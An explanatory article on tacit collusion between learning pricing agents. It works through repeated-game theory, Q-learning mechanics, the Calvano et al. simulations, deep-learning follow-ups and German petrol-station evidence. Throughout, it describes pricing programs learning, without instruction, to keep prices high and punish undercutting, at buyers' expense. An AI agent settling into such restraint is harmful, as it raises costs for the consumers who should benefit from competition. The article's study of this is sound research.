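# Tacit mutual restraint between rival learning agents

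## Repeated rivalry, learning agents and the meaning of "no communication"

Tacit mutual restraint occurs when rivals, without talking to each other, each repeatedly pass up a move that would benefit them more in the short run, and all end up better off than if they had fought. Economists know it best from markets where a few firms keep prices high without forming a cartel. Interest in it has grown because firms now leave many competitive decisions to learning programs, which adjust their behaviour according to what has worked before.

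Suppose two shops sell the same book online, and each leaves its price to such a program. At first the programs undercut each other, a few pennies at a time, until neither shop earns much. Then the undercutting stops, and both prices climb and stay high. The owners have never met, the programs have never exchanged a message, and nobody told either program to go easy on the other. Price-fixing used to involve people plotting together, like the two merchants in a smoke-filled tavern described in Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025). *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) found that programs can keep prices high without communicating, at least in simulated markets. To answer whether programs that attack, outbid or expose one another could settle down in the same way, we first need to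 understand why rivals fight at all.

### One round

The standard model is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players choose between two actions at the same time. For the shops, the actions are keeping the price up and undercutting. "Holding back" and "fighting" are more general names, since the game also fits rivals that sell nothing. In each cell below, A's payoff comes first.

| | B holds back | B fights |
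|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A fights** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A earns 3 by holding back and 5 by fighting. If B fights, A earns 0 by holding back and 1 by fighting. A therefore earns more by fighting whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So if they play only once, both fight and each earns 1, though both could have earned 3. Mutual fighting is the game's only one-shot equilibrium (the Nash equilibrium of a single round), where neither player could gain by changing only its own action. For example, if two shops are in a price war, one that raises its price alone drops from 1 to 0.

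### Many rounds

Shops that compete every day can respond to each other, so a gain today may lead to a loss tomorrow. How much that loss matters depends on the discount factor δ, which is the weight, from 0 to 1, that a player gives to the next round's payoff relative to this round's. One can also read δ as the chance that there will be a next round.

The harshest response is permanent retaliation. Each player holds back until someone fights, and from then on fights forever. If A expects this from B, it can compare two plans:

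- Hold back in every round: 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ).
- Fight now and face retaliation ever after: 5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both by (1 − δ) shows that holding back is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, which means

δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

With δ at 0.9, holding back is worth 30 and fighting 14. With δ at 0.3, the figures are about 4.3 and 5.4, so the threat of retaliation no longer sustains restraint. The threat is credible because once both players are fighting, neither can do better by stopping alone. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, credit this construction to the economist James Friedman and give their own example of a prisoner's dilemma in which restraint first becomes possible at δ = 1/2.

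Retaliation can be temporary, but the shorter it is, the more patient the players must be for it to deter deviation. A deviation, meaning a one-sided departure from restraint, gains 2 today (5 instead of 3). The deviator then loses 2 in each later round of mutual fighting (1 instead of 3). If the players fight for one round and then return to restraint, the loss is 2δ, which is less than the gain whenever δ is below 1. Two rounds of fighting bring the loss to 2δ + 2δ², which is enough once δ reaches about 0.62. A reward-punishment scheme is any strategy that responds to a deviation with aggression severe enough to make the deviation unprofitable.

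This restraint depends on the players not knowing which round is the last. If both know, they will fight in that round because no retaliation can follow. They then have no reason to hold back in the round before it either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

The general result behind these calculations is the folk theorem. Fudenberg and Maskin describe it using the lowest payoff that a player's opponents can force on it. In the game above this minimum is 1, since a player can always secure 1 by fighting. Any feasible pair of average payoffs that gives each player more than this minimum can arise in equilibrium if the players are patient enough.

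The theorem shows only which outcomes are possible, and there are many. Both players might earn 3, or they might take turns exploiting each other and average 2.5. A might hold back in every round while B fights in every other one, which gives A an average of 1.5 and B an average of 4, both still above 1. Permanent fighting also remains an equilibrium, however patient the players are. The theorem does not determine which of these outcomes will occur, or imply that a player who starts out ignorant will reach any of them.

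People don't always settle on restraint, even when it is possible in equilibrium. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pooled laboratory data from 15 papers, covering 2,415 subjects. In the first round of their seventh repeated game, 49% of subjects held back if the game allowed restraint in equilibrium, compared with 14% if it did not. So the threshold matters, but about half the subjects fought even when the game met it. One reason is doubt about the other player. Suppose A thinks B is equally likely to follow permanent retaliation or to fight in every round. Holding back first risks a payoff of 0, and with the payoffs above it is worthwhile only if δ is at least 0.6. In games that passed this stricter test, the share who held back was still only 56%.

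### How a learning program chooses

The calculations so far assume that players know the payoffs and can reason about threats. The pricing programs start without this knowledge or ability. Much of the economic research on them uses Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that keeps a table of estimated long-run payoffs, one for each action in each situation. A program that remembers only the last round of the game above can face four situations (both held back, both fought, only it fought, only the rival fought) and has two actions, so its table has eight entries.

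After each round the program revises one entry, the one for the situation it was in and the action it took:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (payoff received + δ × best estimate in the new situation)

Here α is the learning rate, which sets how far one experience moves the estimate. Say α is 0.1 and δ is 0.9. Both programs held back last round, and in that situation A's table gives 20 for fighting and 19.8 for holding back. A therefore fights. B holds back, so A receives 5. The new situation is "only A fought", where A's best estimate is 12. The revised estimate for fighting is

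0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × (5 + 0.9 × 12) = 18 + 1.58 = 19.58.

This is below 19.8, so the next time both have held back, A will prefer to hold back again. A has become less inclined to attack even though it just earned the highest payoff in the game. The table has no entry for retaliation, but the 12 is low because earlier rounds that followed a one-sided attack went badly, and the update carries that low figure into A's estimate of the value of attacking.

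A program that always took its preferred action would never retry an action it had wrongly rated lower, so it would never correct that estimate. Designers therefore add exploration. In the simplest version, the program picks an action at random with some small probability ε and takes its preferred action otherwise. With two actions and ε at 0.1, it takes the action its table rates lower in about 5 rounds out of 100. Researchers often let ε shrink as training goes on. Exploration costs money in the meantime, and a rival program can't distinguish a random price cut from a deliberate one. Learning is also slow, since each round updates a single table entry. The programs that Calvano and colleagues studied needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle.

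### A second learner

In a stable environment, a single Q-learner's table is mathematically guaranteed to converge on the optimal policy if the program keeps trying every action in every situation and its exploration gradually fades out. An environment is stable, or stationary, if the odds of each payoff and each next situation depend only on the present situation and the action taken, and never change.

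A rival that is also learning breaks this condition. Suppose A holds back after rounds in which both held back. A receives 3 as long as B does the same. If B's table then shifts and B starts to undercut, the same action in the same situation brings A 0, even though demand, costs and the rules of the market have not changed. A's old estimates no longer match B's behaviour, and as A revises them, B's estimates become out of date too. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) treats this as the central difficulty of the field, sometimes known as the moving target problem.

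Learners may still settle without the guarantee. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a survey of the theory, notes that programs which ignore the problem can fail to converge but often do well enough in practice. Calvano and colleagues accept that they have no advance guarantee of a stable outcome, let alone an equilibrium, so they run the programs and check afterwards.

Learning programs can settle on behavior far from what the equilibrium conditions suggest. In *Algorithmic Cooperation*, Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026) had pairs of Q-learners play a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 50, 40, 25 and 12 and δ at 0.75. Restraint is an equilibrium from δ = 0.4, and from about 0.61 it also passes a stricter test that allows for doubt about the rival. People held back about 60% of the time, while the Q-learners held back 0.35% of the time. When the researchers raised δ to 0.95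 and had the programs explore far more, the programs held back slightly more often than people. It seems that the folk theorem is a poor guide to how any particular learner will behave, and that evidence about restraint has to come from watching specific programs in specific games.

### What counts as tacit mutual restraint

Rivals show mutual restraint when each repeatedly acts less aggressively than its best one-shot action and each earns more than if both fought. If two shops each earn 3 in a round when both show restraint and 1 when both fight, shops that show restraint every round clearly qualify. Shops that alternate between the two also qualify, because they each average 2 per round. Kasberger and colleagues often saw this cycle when the reward for restraint was high.

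The definition covers what rivals do and earn, but not why. A reward-punishment scheme may sustain the pattern, or the programs may simply have failed to learn that fighting is profitable. Calvano and colleagues, like many economists, speak of collusion only where there is such a scheme. Collusion can also be defined without this requirement, as mutual restraint at the expense of someone who ought to benefit from the rivalry, such as the people who buy the books. The relationship between an agent and its principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts, also matters. Each shop owner is a principal and profits from the high price, but a principal who wanted a fight would object to the restraint.

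Restraint is tacit when the rivals reach it with no messages and no agreement, and each sees only the other's moves and the results. This excludes cases where a program can read its rival's source code, because even without receiving a message, it would know much more than the rival's moves reveal.

"No communication" is hard to define because a move can carry information. Unlike a move, a message has no direct effect on payoffs, as when one shop's program sends the other a note proposing a higher price. Such messages change the problem enough to require a different threshold. In *Equilibrium selection in infinitely repeated games with communication*, Andres (2024) derived one, a critical discount factor for players who can talk before they choose their strategies, and found it useful for predicting cooperation in the laboratory.

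A shop can also signal by raising its price first and accepting a few rounds at 0 in the hope that the other shop will follow. This restraint is still tacit, since only prices pass between the shops and either may ignore them. It would stop being tacit if the owners had agreed beforehand that a price ending in 7 means "follow me up", because the price would then be a message in an agreed code.

The rival may also merely observe the move. A basic Q-learner does not estimate what its rival will conclude from a price. It chooses a price by consulting its table or exploring at random, and that price becomes part of the situation in which the other program next chooses. From outside, this can look exactly like signalling. Hartline (2026) makes a similar point in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*: nobody can distinguish a seller that deliberately leads with a high price from an ignorant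 one that posts a high price without knowing whether it is good. The definition of "tacit" therefore depends on what passes between the rivals, regardless of their intentions. The law similarly focuses on explicit agreements, as Hartline notes, and *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* argues that programs that come to collude without human involvement do not violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American ban on agreements to restrain trade.

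Rivals that hold back only because both are exhausted are not showing mutual restraint. For example, two shops may have almost run out of stock, so that a price cut would attract customers they can't supply. If this lowers every payoff from fighting by 3, fighting yields 2 against a rival that holds back and −2 against one that fights, while holding back still yields 3 and 0. Holding back is then the best one-shot action, so neither shop gives up a short-term gain by doing it. The prices look the same as under mutual restraint, so an observer would have to wait for new stock to arrive and see whether the shops still held back. If exhaustion lowers the payoffs from fighting by only 0.5, fighting is still the best one-shot action, but the δ needed to sustain restraint falls from 0.5 to 0.375. Some real cases are probably of this mixed kind, with fatigue making restraint easier without fully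 explaining it.

The other case is two copies of one program. If both owners buy the same software, and each copy builds its own table from its own sales, any restraint they reach is tacit. Identical code may make the copies react alike, but it passes no information between them. Copies that share a single table are a different matter. Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023) proved in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* that a learner in this arrangement can move from constant fighting to a strategy named Pavlov, given sufficiently optimistic starting estimates. Pavlov holds back after any round in which both players did the same thing, and fights after any other. It therefore punishes a deviation with a single round of mutual fighting, which is too little to deter deviation at payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. If the reward for mutual restraint is 4 instead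 of 3, the punishment can be enough once δ exceeds 1/3.

The resulting play is mutual restraint, but it is hard to call it tacit, because the shared table gives each copy all of the other's experience. Sharing also removes much of the temptation to fight, an advantage that separate shops with separate tables lack. In the simplest version of the proof, there is no exploration and both copies have just fought. They face the same situation and consult the same entries, so they always make the same move, and the learner only compares the payoffs of 3 and 1, never receiving 5 or 0. A harder theorem in the same paper allows some exploration, so the copies sometimes make different moves, but they still update the same table.

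## Pricing experiments in which Q-learners stop undercutting each other

Calvano and colleagues gave each seller its own Q-table, so any restraint between two sellers could arise only through the prices they set. Many later studies use the same market but change the learning program or one of the conditions.

### The market and the programs

Two sellers offer similar but not identical products, and each unit costs 1 to make. Both sellers set their prices at the same time in every period. A seller that undercuts its rival wins many of the rival's customers but not all of them, and some customers buy from neither seller. The one-shot equilibrium price is about 1.47. The monopoly price, which would maximise the sellers' combined profit, is about 1.93.

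Each program chooses from 15 evenly spaced prices, which run from slightly below 1.47 to slightly above 1.93. It remembers only the two prices from the last period, so its table covers 15 × 15 = 225 situations with 15 choices in each, or 3,375 entries. The discount factor δ is 0.95.

At first the programs explore in every period, meaning that they choose prices at random, and then they explore less and less often. In the setting that Calvano and colleagues examined most closely, a program still explores in about 67% of periods after 100,000 periods, and in under 2% after a million. A session ends once neither program has changed its preferred price in any of the 225 situations for 100,000 periods in a row. Nearly all sessions ended this way. The researchers ran 1,000 sessions per setting and tried 10,000 combinations of learning rate and the rate at which exploration declines.

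### How much the sellers gained

The profit gain Δ shows where profit lies between the one-shot equilibrium and full monopoly:

Δ = (average profit − one-shot equilibrium profit) / (monopoly profit − one-shot equilibrium profit)

In this market each seller earns about 0.223 per period at the one-shot equilibrium and 0.3375 at the monopoly price. If two programs end up earning 0.320 each, then

Δ = (0.320 − 0.223) / (0.3375 − 0.223) = 0.097 / 0.1145 ≈ 0.85.

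Prices can be further from the monopoly level than Δ suggests, because profit changes little near the monopoly price. If both sellers charge 1.78, Δ is about 0.87, although the price is only about two thirds of the way from 1.47 to 1.93.

The average Δ was between 70% and 90% across the learning settings, and 85% in the one that the researchers examined most closely. In 28% of sessions both programs charged the same constant price, in 37% they charged different constant prices, and in the rest they cycled through two or more prices. In about half the sessions, each program's final behaviour was a best response to the other's. The average loss from falling short of a best response was only 0.2%, so replacing either program with a cleverer one would have gained very little.

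### When restraint weakens

If the threat of retaliation keeps prices up, restraint should fade when the programs give little weight to future profits. Δ fell steadily as Calvano and colleagues lowered δ, reaching about 16% at δ = 0.35. That figure overstates the restraint, because none of the 15 available prices matches the one-shot equilibrium, and charging the next price up would by itself give a Δ of about 12%. Programs with no memory, which can't respond to a price cut, had a Δ only slightly above that 12%. Contrary to the theory, Δ rose a little when δ fell below 0.35. The researchers suspect this is because a low δ also makes new experience displace old experience too quickly in the table.

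They also changed the market itself, one feature at a time:

| Market | Profit gain Δ |
|---|---|
| Two sellers, equal costs, steady demand | 85% |
| Three sellers | 64% |
| Four sellers | 56% |
| One seller's cost is 0.5 instead of 1 | 76% |
| One seller's cost is 0.25 instead of 1 | 71% |
| Demand varies at random, smaller swings | 80% |
| Demand varies at random, larger swings | 70% |
| 100 possible prices instead of 15 | 70% |
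| An extra seller enters and leaves at random | under 60% |

Δ falls with more sellers partly because learning becomes harder. A third seller expands each Q-table from 3,375 entries to about 50,000. With more exploration to compensate, Δ for three sellers rose to nearly 75%.

When costs were unequal, the higher-cost seller gained proportionally more from restraint. Total profit would have been highest if the lower-cost seller had served more of the market, but the sellers had no way to compensate each other for lost sales. Random demand disrupted restraint less than one might expect, probably because each seller still saw its rival's price, so it couldn't mistake weak demand for a secret price cut.

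Random entry and exit disrupted restraint most. Both programs played best responses in fewer than 10% of those sessions, punishments were mild, and a sizeable share of price cuts were profitable.

### A forced price cut

High prices alone don't show why neither seller undercuts the other, so Calvano and colleagues switched off learning and exploration in the trained programs and then forced one of them to cut its price for a single period. The rival followed the behaviour it had already learned, and the program that had been forced to cut did the same from the next period.

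Suppose both programs have settled at a price of 1.78, where each earns about 0.32 per period. The prices below are averages across sessions, and the profits are calculated from the study's demand formula.

- **Period 1.** The researchers force A down to 1.58, close to its most profitable one-period price. B stays at 1.78. A's profit rises to about 0.35, while B's falls to about 0.22.
- **Period 2.** B cuts its price by about 13%, to roughly 1.54. A is free to choose again, but it charges about 1.55 instead of going back to 1.78. It earns about 0.25, so it has already lost more than twice what it gained in period 1.
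- **Period 3 onwards.** Both prices climb back gradually. In most cases the punishment is over after 5 to 7 periods.

The price cut reduced A's discounted profits by 3% to 4% on average. Cuts of other sizes had similar effects, and in more than 95% of cases the cut did not raise discounted profits.

This punishment is milder than the permanent retaliation in the textbook calculation, which none of the programs learned. While the programs were still exploring, permanent retaliation would have turned the first random price cut into an endless price war. The punishment could also be harsher, since 1.54 is still above the one-shot equilibrium price.

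Small price cuts provide some evidence that prices do not simply drift back to their resting point after any disturbance. When the researchers cut A's price only from 1.78 to 1.74, B still dropped to about 1.54 in the next period, and A cut its own price by a further 11%. A did this although the last price it had seen from B was 1.78, which suggests that its table already held low values for what follows a price cut. Punishments were also harsher in the learning settings where Δ was higher. Later researchers dispute whether such a test proves that the threat of punishment keeps prices high.

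### Hundreds of thousands of periods

The main limitation Calvano and colleagues concede is that learning takes a long time. Sessions needed from about 400,000 to several million periods, with an average of 850,000 at the midpoint of the learning settings. A session of 850,000 periods would take about eight years if sellers changed their prices every five minutes, and 97 years if they changed them hourly.

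Profits began to rise well before the programs' strategies had settled. Firms could train their programs in simulation before using them, although programs trained with one partner at first lose most of their restraint when paired with a new one.

The researchers also acknowledge that they tested most complications separately and that competing firms may use different kinds of program. They did not study lasting changes in one firm's costs. If a rival lowers its price because its costs have fallen, a program that can't see those costs can't tell whether the cut is a deviation, so it may punish the rival.

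It is also unclear how many firms use programs like these. Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2025), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion*, see little evidence that Q-learning is important or widespread in commercial pricing.

### Faster learners

Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network. Trying one price then also changes the estimates for similar prices, which can make learning much faster.

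Early studies disagreed about whether deep Q-networks (Q-learning with a neural network) stop undercutting each other. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a critical review, reports that one study found they learned to collude faster than table-based Q-learners but earned slightly lower profits, while another found no collusion. When researchers matched a table-based Q-learner with a deep Q-network, the deep learner exploited its slower rival, which supports concerns about firms using different programs.

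The type of market also affects whether learning agents collude. In *Algorithmic Collusion in Dynamic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Deng, Schiffer and Bichler compared table-based Q-learning with several deep methods in three markets. Table-based Q-learners colluded in all three. The deep learners always colluded when sellers had limited production capacity, but in a market with the kind of demand that Calvano and colleagues used, some runs ended in collusion and others in competition. Methods that learn from their current behaviour and explore as part of it, such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO), colluded less but were still able to. *By Fair Means or Foul* (2024) likewise found that both PPO and deep Q-networks could reach prices above the competitive level without being told to.

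Frick (2026) tested speed most directly in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, using a method called soft actor-critic in the market that Calvano and colleagues designed. One of its networks estimates how profitable each price will be, and another chooses prices, with more randomness where the estimates are less certain. After 50,000 periods, Δ ranged from 10% to 60% across 100 runs, with a mean of about 30%. Frick then forced one-period price cuts, 36% of which weren't profitable. Most of the profitable ones gained the deviator hundredths of a percent or less.

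These results are much weaker than those for Q-learning. Sellers that picked prices at random would have a Δ of about 40% in this market, so a Δ of 30% is not in itself a sign of learned restraint. The 36% is also hard to interpret on its own, because 41% of forced cuts were unprofitable after 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to the one-shot equilibrium. Near that equilibrium, a seller gains little from a cut even if nobody punishes it. The better evidence comes from the runs that passed the test, in which the rival punished the cut for one period and both prices then gradually returned to their earlier level.

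PPO was much faster in Frick's tests, with a Δ above 80% after about 5,000 periods. But it charged high prices whatever the rival did, so a rival could have undercut it without being punished. High prices can therefore appear quickly without a reward-punishment scheme.

### Taking turns, changing demand and limited stock

In Klein's *Autonomous algorithmic collusion*, Q-learning sellers take turns setting prices instead of moving at the same time. With few possible prices, the sellers can settle on a collusive equilibrium. With more possible prices, they increasingly end up in price cycles, though prices remain above the competitive level.

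In *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (2025), the programs could see whether demand was high or low before they set their prices. They kept prices fairly high when demand was low and lowered them when it was high. This fits the theory of restraint. Undercutting a rival wins more sales in a boom, while the punishment comes later, when demand may be back to normal, so a lower price in the boom reduces the temptation to undercut. The pattern disappeared when only one of the two programs could see demand.

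Friedrich, Pásztor and Ramponi (2024), in *Learning Collusion in Episodic, Inventory-Constrained Markets*, studied sellers with limited stock and a deadline, such as airlines selling seats on the same route. Each selling season lasted 20 periods, then restarted. Because the last period was known, the backward reasoning from the repeated prisoner's dilemma applies, and restraint should in theory be impossible.

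The programs still limited their undercutting, though less than in the endless game. On an index similar to Δ, pairs of PPO programs scored 0.43 and pairs of deep Q-networks 0.23. Within a season, the deep Q-networks gradually raised their prices together, then both cut them near the end. They had apparently learned that nobody can punish a late price cut, but hadn't applied the same reasoning to earlier periods. Longer seasons produced more restraint, while smaller stocks produced less.

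Limited stock raises the competitive price by itself, because a seller that is about to run out gains little from attracting more customers. In the main version of this market, the competitive price was 1.69, compared with 1.47 without the stock limit, so a given score on the index corresponds to a smaller price rise.

The punishments were also weak. When the researchers forced one deep Q-network to cut its price, it roughly broke even over the season, and its rival lost only 0.2% of its profit. Friedrich and colleagues still describe the behaviour as a reward-punishment scheme, because the programs learned to respond to a rival's price cut by lowering their own prices. But a program that roughly breaks even after cutting its price has little reason not to do it again, so these punishments were probably a weaker deterrent than those in the original experiment.

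### German petrol stations

Simulations can't show whether any of this happens in real markets. The best-known field study, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2021), examined petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. It used detailed price records for every station from 2016 to 2018.

"Algorithmic Pricing and Competition" had no record of which German petrol stations used pricing software, so it inferred adoption from sudden changes in how often a station changed its price, how large the changes were, and how quickly it responded to a rival. It counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these shifted within four weeks. About 30% of stations met this test, and most of the shifts occurred in mid-2017.

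Simply comparing adopters with other stations could mislead, since a station with a skilled manager might both adopt the software and earn more. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted. A brand's head office can subsidise the software and train staff, but its decision shouldn't depend on how well one station is run.

Adoption raised margins by about 9% on average. To check whether weaker competition was responsible, the researchers compared different local markets:

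| Local market | Change in average margin |
|---|---|
| One station, which adopts | No significant change |
| Two stations, one adopts | No change |
| Two stations, both adopt | About 38% higher |

The size of the last effect is uncertain. The 38% comes from the 2021 version of the study, but Bichler and colleagues cite the figure as 28%. Assad and colleagues found the same pattern in the version they published in 2024, where margins in markets with two or three stations rose only if every station adopted pricing algorithms.

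This pattern counts against the most innocent explanation, that the software predicts demand or follows wholesale prices better, because those improvements should also benefit a station without local competitors or a lone adopter with one rival. A change in competition is therefore the more likely cause. The evidence is indirect, because the researchers had to infer adoption, and a brand that introduced the software might have changed other parts of its pricing at the same time. Clark and Ershov, two of the researchers, wrote in a summary that adoption "may have softened competition".

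Evidence that the programs learned not to undercut each other is weaker. Margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted them, as one would expect if the programs needed time to learn. Stations in these markets also became more likely to cut prices immediately after a rival did, but no more likely to follow a price rise. Undercutting therefore became less profitable, as it did in the simulations.

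But a fixed rule that matches every price cut would produce the same response without any learning. The delay could also have come from managers or software suppliers adjusting the settings as they saw what worked. Assad and colleagues couldn't look inside the software, so their data don't distinguish between these possibilities. The data also don't show whether competing stations bought programs from the same supplier. If a supplier's program used both stations' private data to set their prices, the restraint wouldn't be tacit in the sense used here.

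The timing is also hard to reconcile with the simulations. Frick notes that prices at these stations changed about once an hour. At that rate, a year contains about 8,760 periods, which is about 1% of the 850,000 that the Q-learners needed and less than a fifth of the 50,000 in Frick's own experiment. If the petrol programs learned restraint from experience, either they learned it much faster than the simulated ones or their suppliers had trained them beforehand.

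Evidence from other markets is also mixed. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites work by Musolff on Amazon sellers whose price changes look like tacit collusion. It also cites Brown and MacKay, who found that prices rise for all sellers when some can change theirs faster than others. Bichler and colleagues describe an explicit agreement in Britain, where online poster sellers used simple pricing programs to carry out a cartel.

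## Threats, coupled learning and untried deviations as explanations

Two sellers may keep their prices high because undercutting would be unprofitable, or because neither has discovered that it would be profitable. The petrol data can't show which is true, but in a simulation researchers can read the trained tables. In *Learning to Charge More*, Chica, Guo and Lerman (2026) borrow two terms for this difference from a 2023 paper by Calvano and co-authors. Collusion is genuine if a reward-punishment scheme sustains the high prices, and spurious if the programs merely fail to find profitable undercutting. The difference matters when a program meets a new opponent, because a threat can deter a rival that searches for profitable price cuts, but two sellers that simply haven't found such cuts have no protection against a third that knows about them.

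### Learned threats

According to Calvano and colleagues, the programs learn by trial and error that undercutting leads to low profits later, and they learn how to respond when a rival undercuts. After a cut, both programs tend to charge low prices for a while, and a seller does best by charging a low price when its rival does. Each program's response makes the other's worthwhile, though neither has any concept of a threat.

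If threats of punishment keep prices high, programs that have no memory or give no weight to the future should compete. A price cut should lead to low prices that cost the deviator more than it gained. Each program's behaviour should also be close to a best response to the other's. Calvano and colleagues found all of this, at least approximately. They tested memory because Waltman and Kaymak had found in 2008 that short-sighted Q-learners without memory held back even more than those with it. A program that can't remember a deviation can't punish it, so that restraint must have had another cause. In Calvano and colleagues' experiment, the sessions in which both programs played best responses had an average Δ of 85%, the same as sessions overall, which suggests that high prices did not depend on obvious mistakes.

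### Coupling between programs without memory

*Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) explains how programs without memory can hold back. The mechanism is coupling, a statistical link between two learners' estimates that arises because each learner's payoffs depend on the other's moves.

In one of their examples, two sellers with no costs can each charge 0.5 or 2. Buyers go to the cheaper seller, and total demand is 3 minus the lower price. If both charge 2, they share a demand of 1 and earn 1 each. If both charge 0.5, they share a demand of 2.5 and earn 0.625 each. If only one charges 0.5, it earns 1.25 and the other earns nothing. Each seller therefore earns more at the low price whatever its rival does, so the only one-shot equilibrium is for both to charge 0.5.

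A program without memory has a table with two entries, one for each price, and updates only the entry for the price it charged. To keep the arithmetic short, the programs here count only the current round's payoff and have a learning rate of 0.2, so a new estimate is 80% old estimate and 20% latest payoff. Both programs start with estimates of 1.00 for the high price and 0.95 for the low one. In round 1, A explores and charges 0.5. After that, both programs always charge the price with the higher estimate.

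| Round | A's price | B's price | A's estimates afterwards (for 2 / for 0.5) | B's estimates afterwards (for 2 / for 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.000 / 1.010 | 0.800 / 0.950 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.000 / 0.933 | 0.800 / 0.885 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.800 / 0.933 | 0.800 / 0.958 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.800 / 0.871 | 0.800 / 0.891 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.800 / 0.822 | 0.800 / 0.838 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.800 / 0.783 | 0.800 / 0.795 |
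| 7 | 2 | 2 | 0.840 / 0.783 | 0.840 / 0.795 |

A's random price cut takes B's sales, so B's estimate for the high price drops to 0.8 and B switches to the low price. A returns to the high price of 2 in round 3, earns nothing, and lowers its own estimate for that price to 0.8. The two sellers' tables are now nearly identical. Both charge 0.5 and earn 0.625, which lowers their low-price estimates together. After round 6 both of these estimates are below 0.8, so the sellers return to the high price in the same round.

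A seller that raised its price alone would have earned nothing. The price war ends because the programs' shared losses lower their estimates together, and because, after round 3, neither tries the high price while the other is charging the low one. Their estimate of 0.8 for the high price comes mostly from earlier rounds in which both charged it. More exploration would correct that estimate. If A tried the high price twice while B was charging 0.5, its estimate for the high price would fall from 0.8 to 0.51. A would then stay at 0.5, because it earns more, 0.625, when both charge the low price.

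Coupling therefore requires infrequent exploration. Banchio and Mantegazza calculate how infrequent for a game in which two players each decide whether to put $2 into a shared pot. The pot grows by a factor g between 1 and 2, and the players then split it equally. For programs that start with identical estimates, coupling is possible only if the exploration rate ε is below

1 − √((2 − g)/g).

The limit is about 0.67 at g = 1.8, far above the 0.1 or less that researchers typically use, and about 0.18 at g = 1.2. Below the limit, coupled programs can alternate between cooperating and defecting, cooperating at least half the time. They can also defect permanently, and their starting estimates determine which outcome they reach.

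### Updating the estimates for untaken actions

Coupling disappears if each program also updates its estimate for the price it did not charge, using what that price would have earned against the rival's actual price. Researchers call this synchronous updating.

With the same starting estimates and both sellers at a price of 2, each program calculates that a price of 0.5 would have earned 1.25. Its low-price estimate rises to 1.01 after one round, even without exploration, and both programs switch to 0.5. Each then calculates that a price of 2 would have earned nothing, so its high-price estimate falls to 0.8, then to 0.64, and continues towards 0. The low-price estimate never falls below 0.625, so neither program goes back to 2.

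Banchio and Mantegazza prove more generally that if one action is best whatever the rivals do, a program that updates all its estimates at the same rate will learn to take it, provided the rivals keep trying all their actions. They extend the result to a market that Asker, Fershtman and Pakes had simulated, with 100 possible prices and a unit cost of 2. In those simulations, prices were high when the programs updated only their estimate for the price they had chosen, and competitive when they updated their estimates for all prices (synchronous updating). The theory predicts a price of 2.03 or 2.13 under synchronous updating. A real seller can update this way only if it knows enough about demand to work out what other prices would have earned.

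### Why the original programs needed memory

Differences in exploration probably reconcile coupling with the results of the memoryless programs that Calvano and colleagues tested, whose Δ was barely above the 12% that the coarse price grid can produce by itself. Banchio and Mantegazza's simulations used a constant exploration rate of 0.1 and starting estimates higher than any payoff the programs could obtain. The pricing programs' exploration instead faded over time, adding up to about 250,000 random choices at the settings that Calvano and colleagues examined most closely. A memoryless program spreads these choices over only 15 entries, so it tries each price about 17,000 times.

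While exploration is frequent, competition is the only stable outcome. By the time exploration becomes rare enough for coupling, the programs are already competing and tend to keep competing. This is an inference, because the two studies used different games, but it fits both sets of results.

Calvano and colleagues infer that programs with memory charge more because they have learned more sophisticated strategies. But memory also expands the table from 15 entries to 3,375, so the same amount of exploration tests each entry much less thoroughly. The high prices in the memory test could therefore come from the ability to punish or from gaps in what the programs have tried.

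### Profitable price cuts that nobody finds

According to Chica and colleagues, Abada and Lambin attribute seemingly collusive outcomes among Q-learners to imperfect exploration. On this account, undercutting would be profitable, but the programs stop exploring before they learn this, and nothing corrects the mistake afterwards.

The example with prices of 0.5 and 2 shows how this can happen. Suppose every entry in both tables starts at 0, and both sellers happen to charge 2 while they explore. They earn 1 in each round, so their estimates for the high price become positive, while those for the low price stay at 0. If exploration ends there, both will charge 2 forever. Neither has undercut the other, so neither table contains evidence that undercutting pays.

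Chica and colleagues prove that this kind of lock-in has a positive probability for any number of firms and any finite set of prices. They also calculate a minimum for that probability from a single history in which every firm charges the high price in every round of exploration. In their model, a program explores by choosing at random but is more likely to choose prices with higher estimates, so in this example each seller picks 2 with a probability of at least one half. Over ten rounds, the minimum probability that both sellers always pick 2 is therefore only about one in a million. Other histories may also lead to lock-in, so the true probability could be much higher, but the proof does not show that lock-in is common.

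The same argument works for the competitive price, because it requires only that the price earn a positive profit. The sellers may therefore end up at either price, depending on what they happened to try. However, Chica and colleagues identify conditions under which table-based programs do learn to punish through permanent retaliation, which is an equilibrium if the firms are patient enough.

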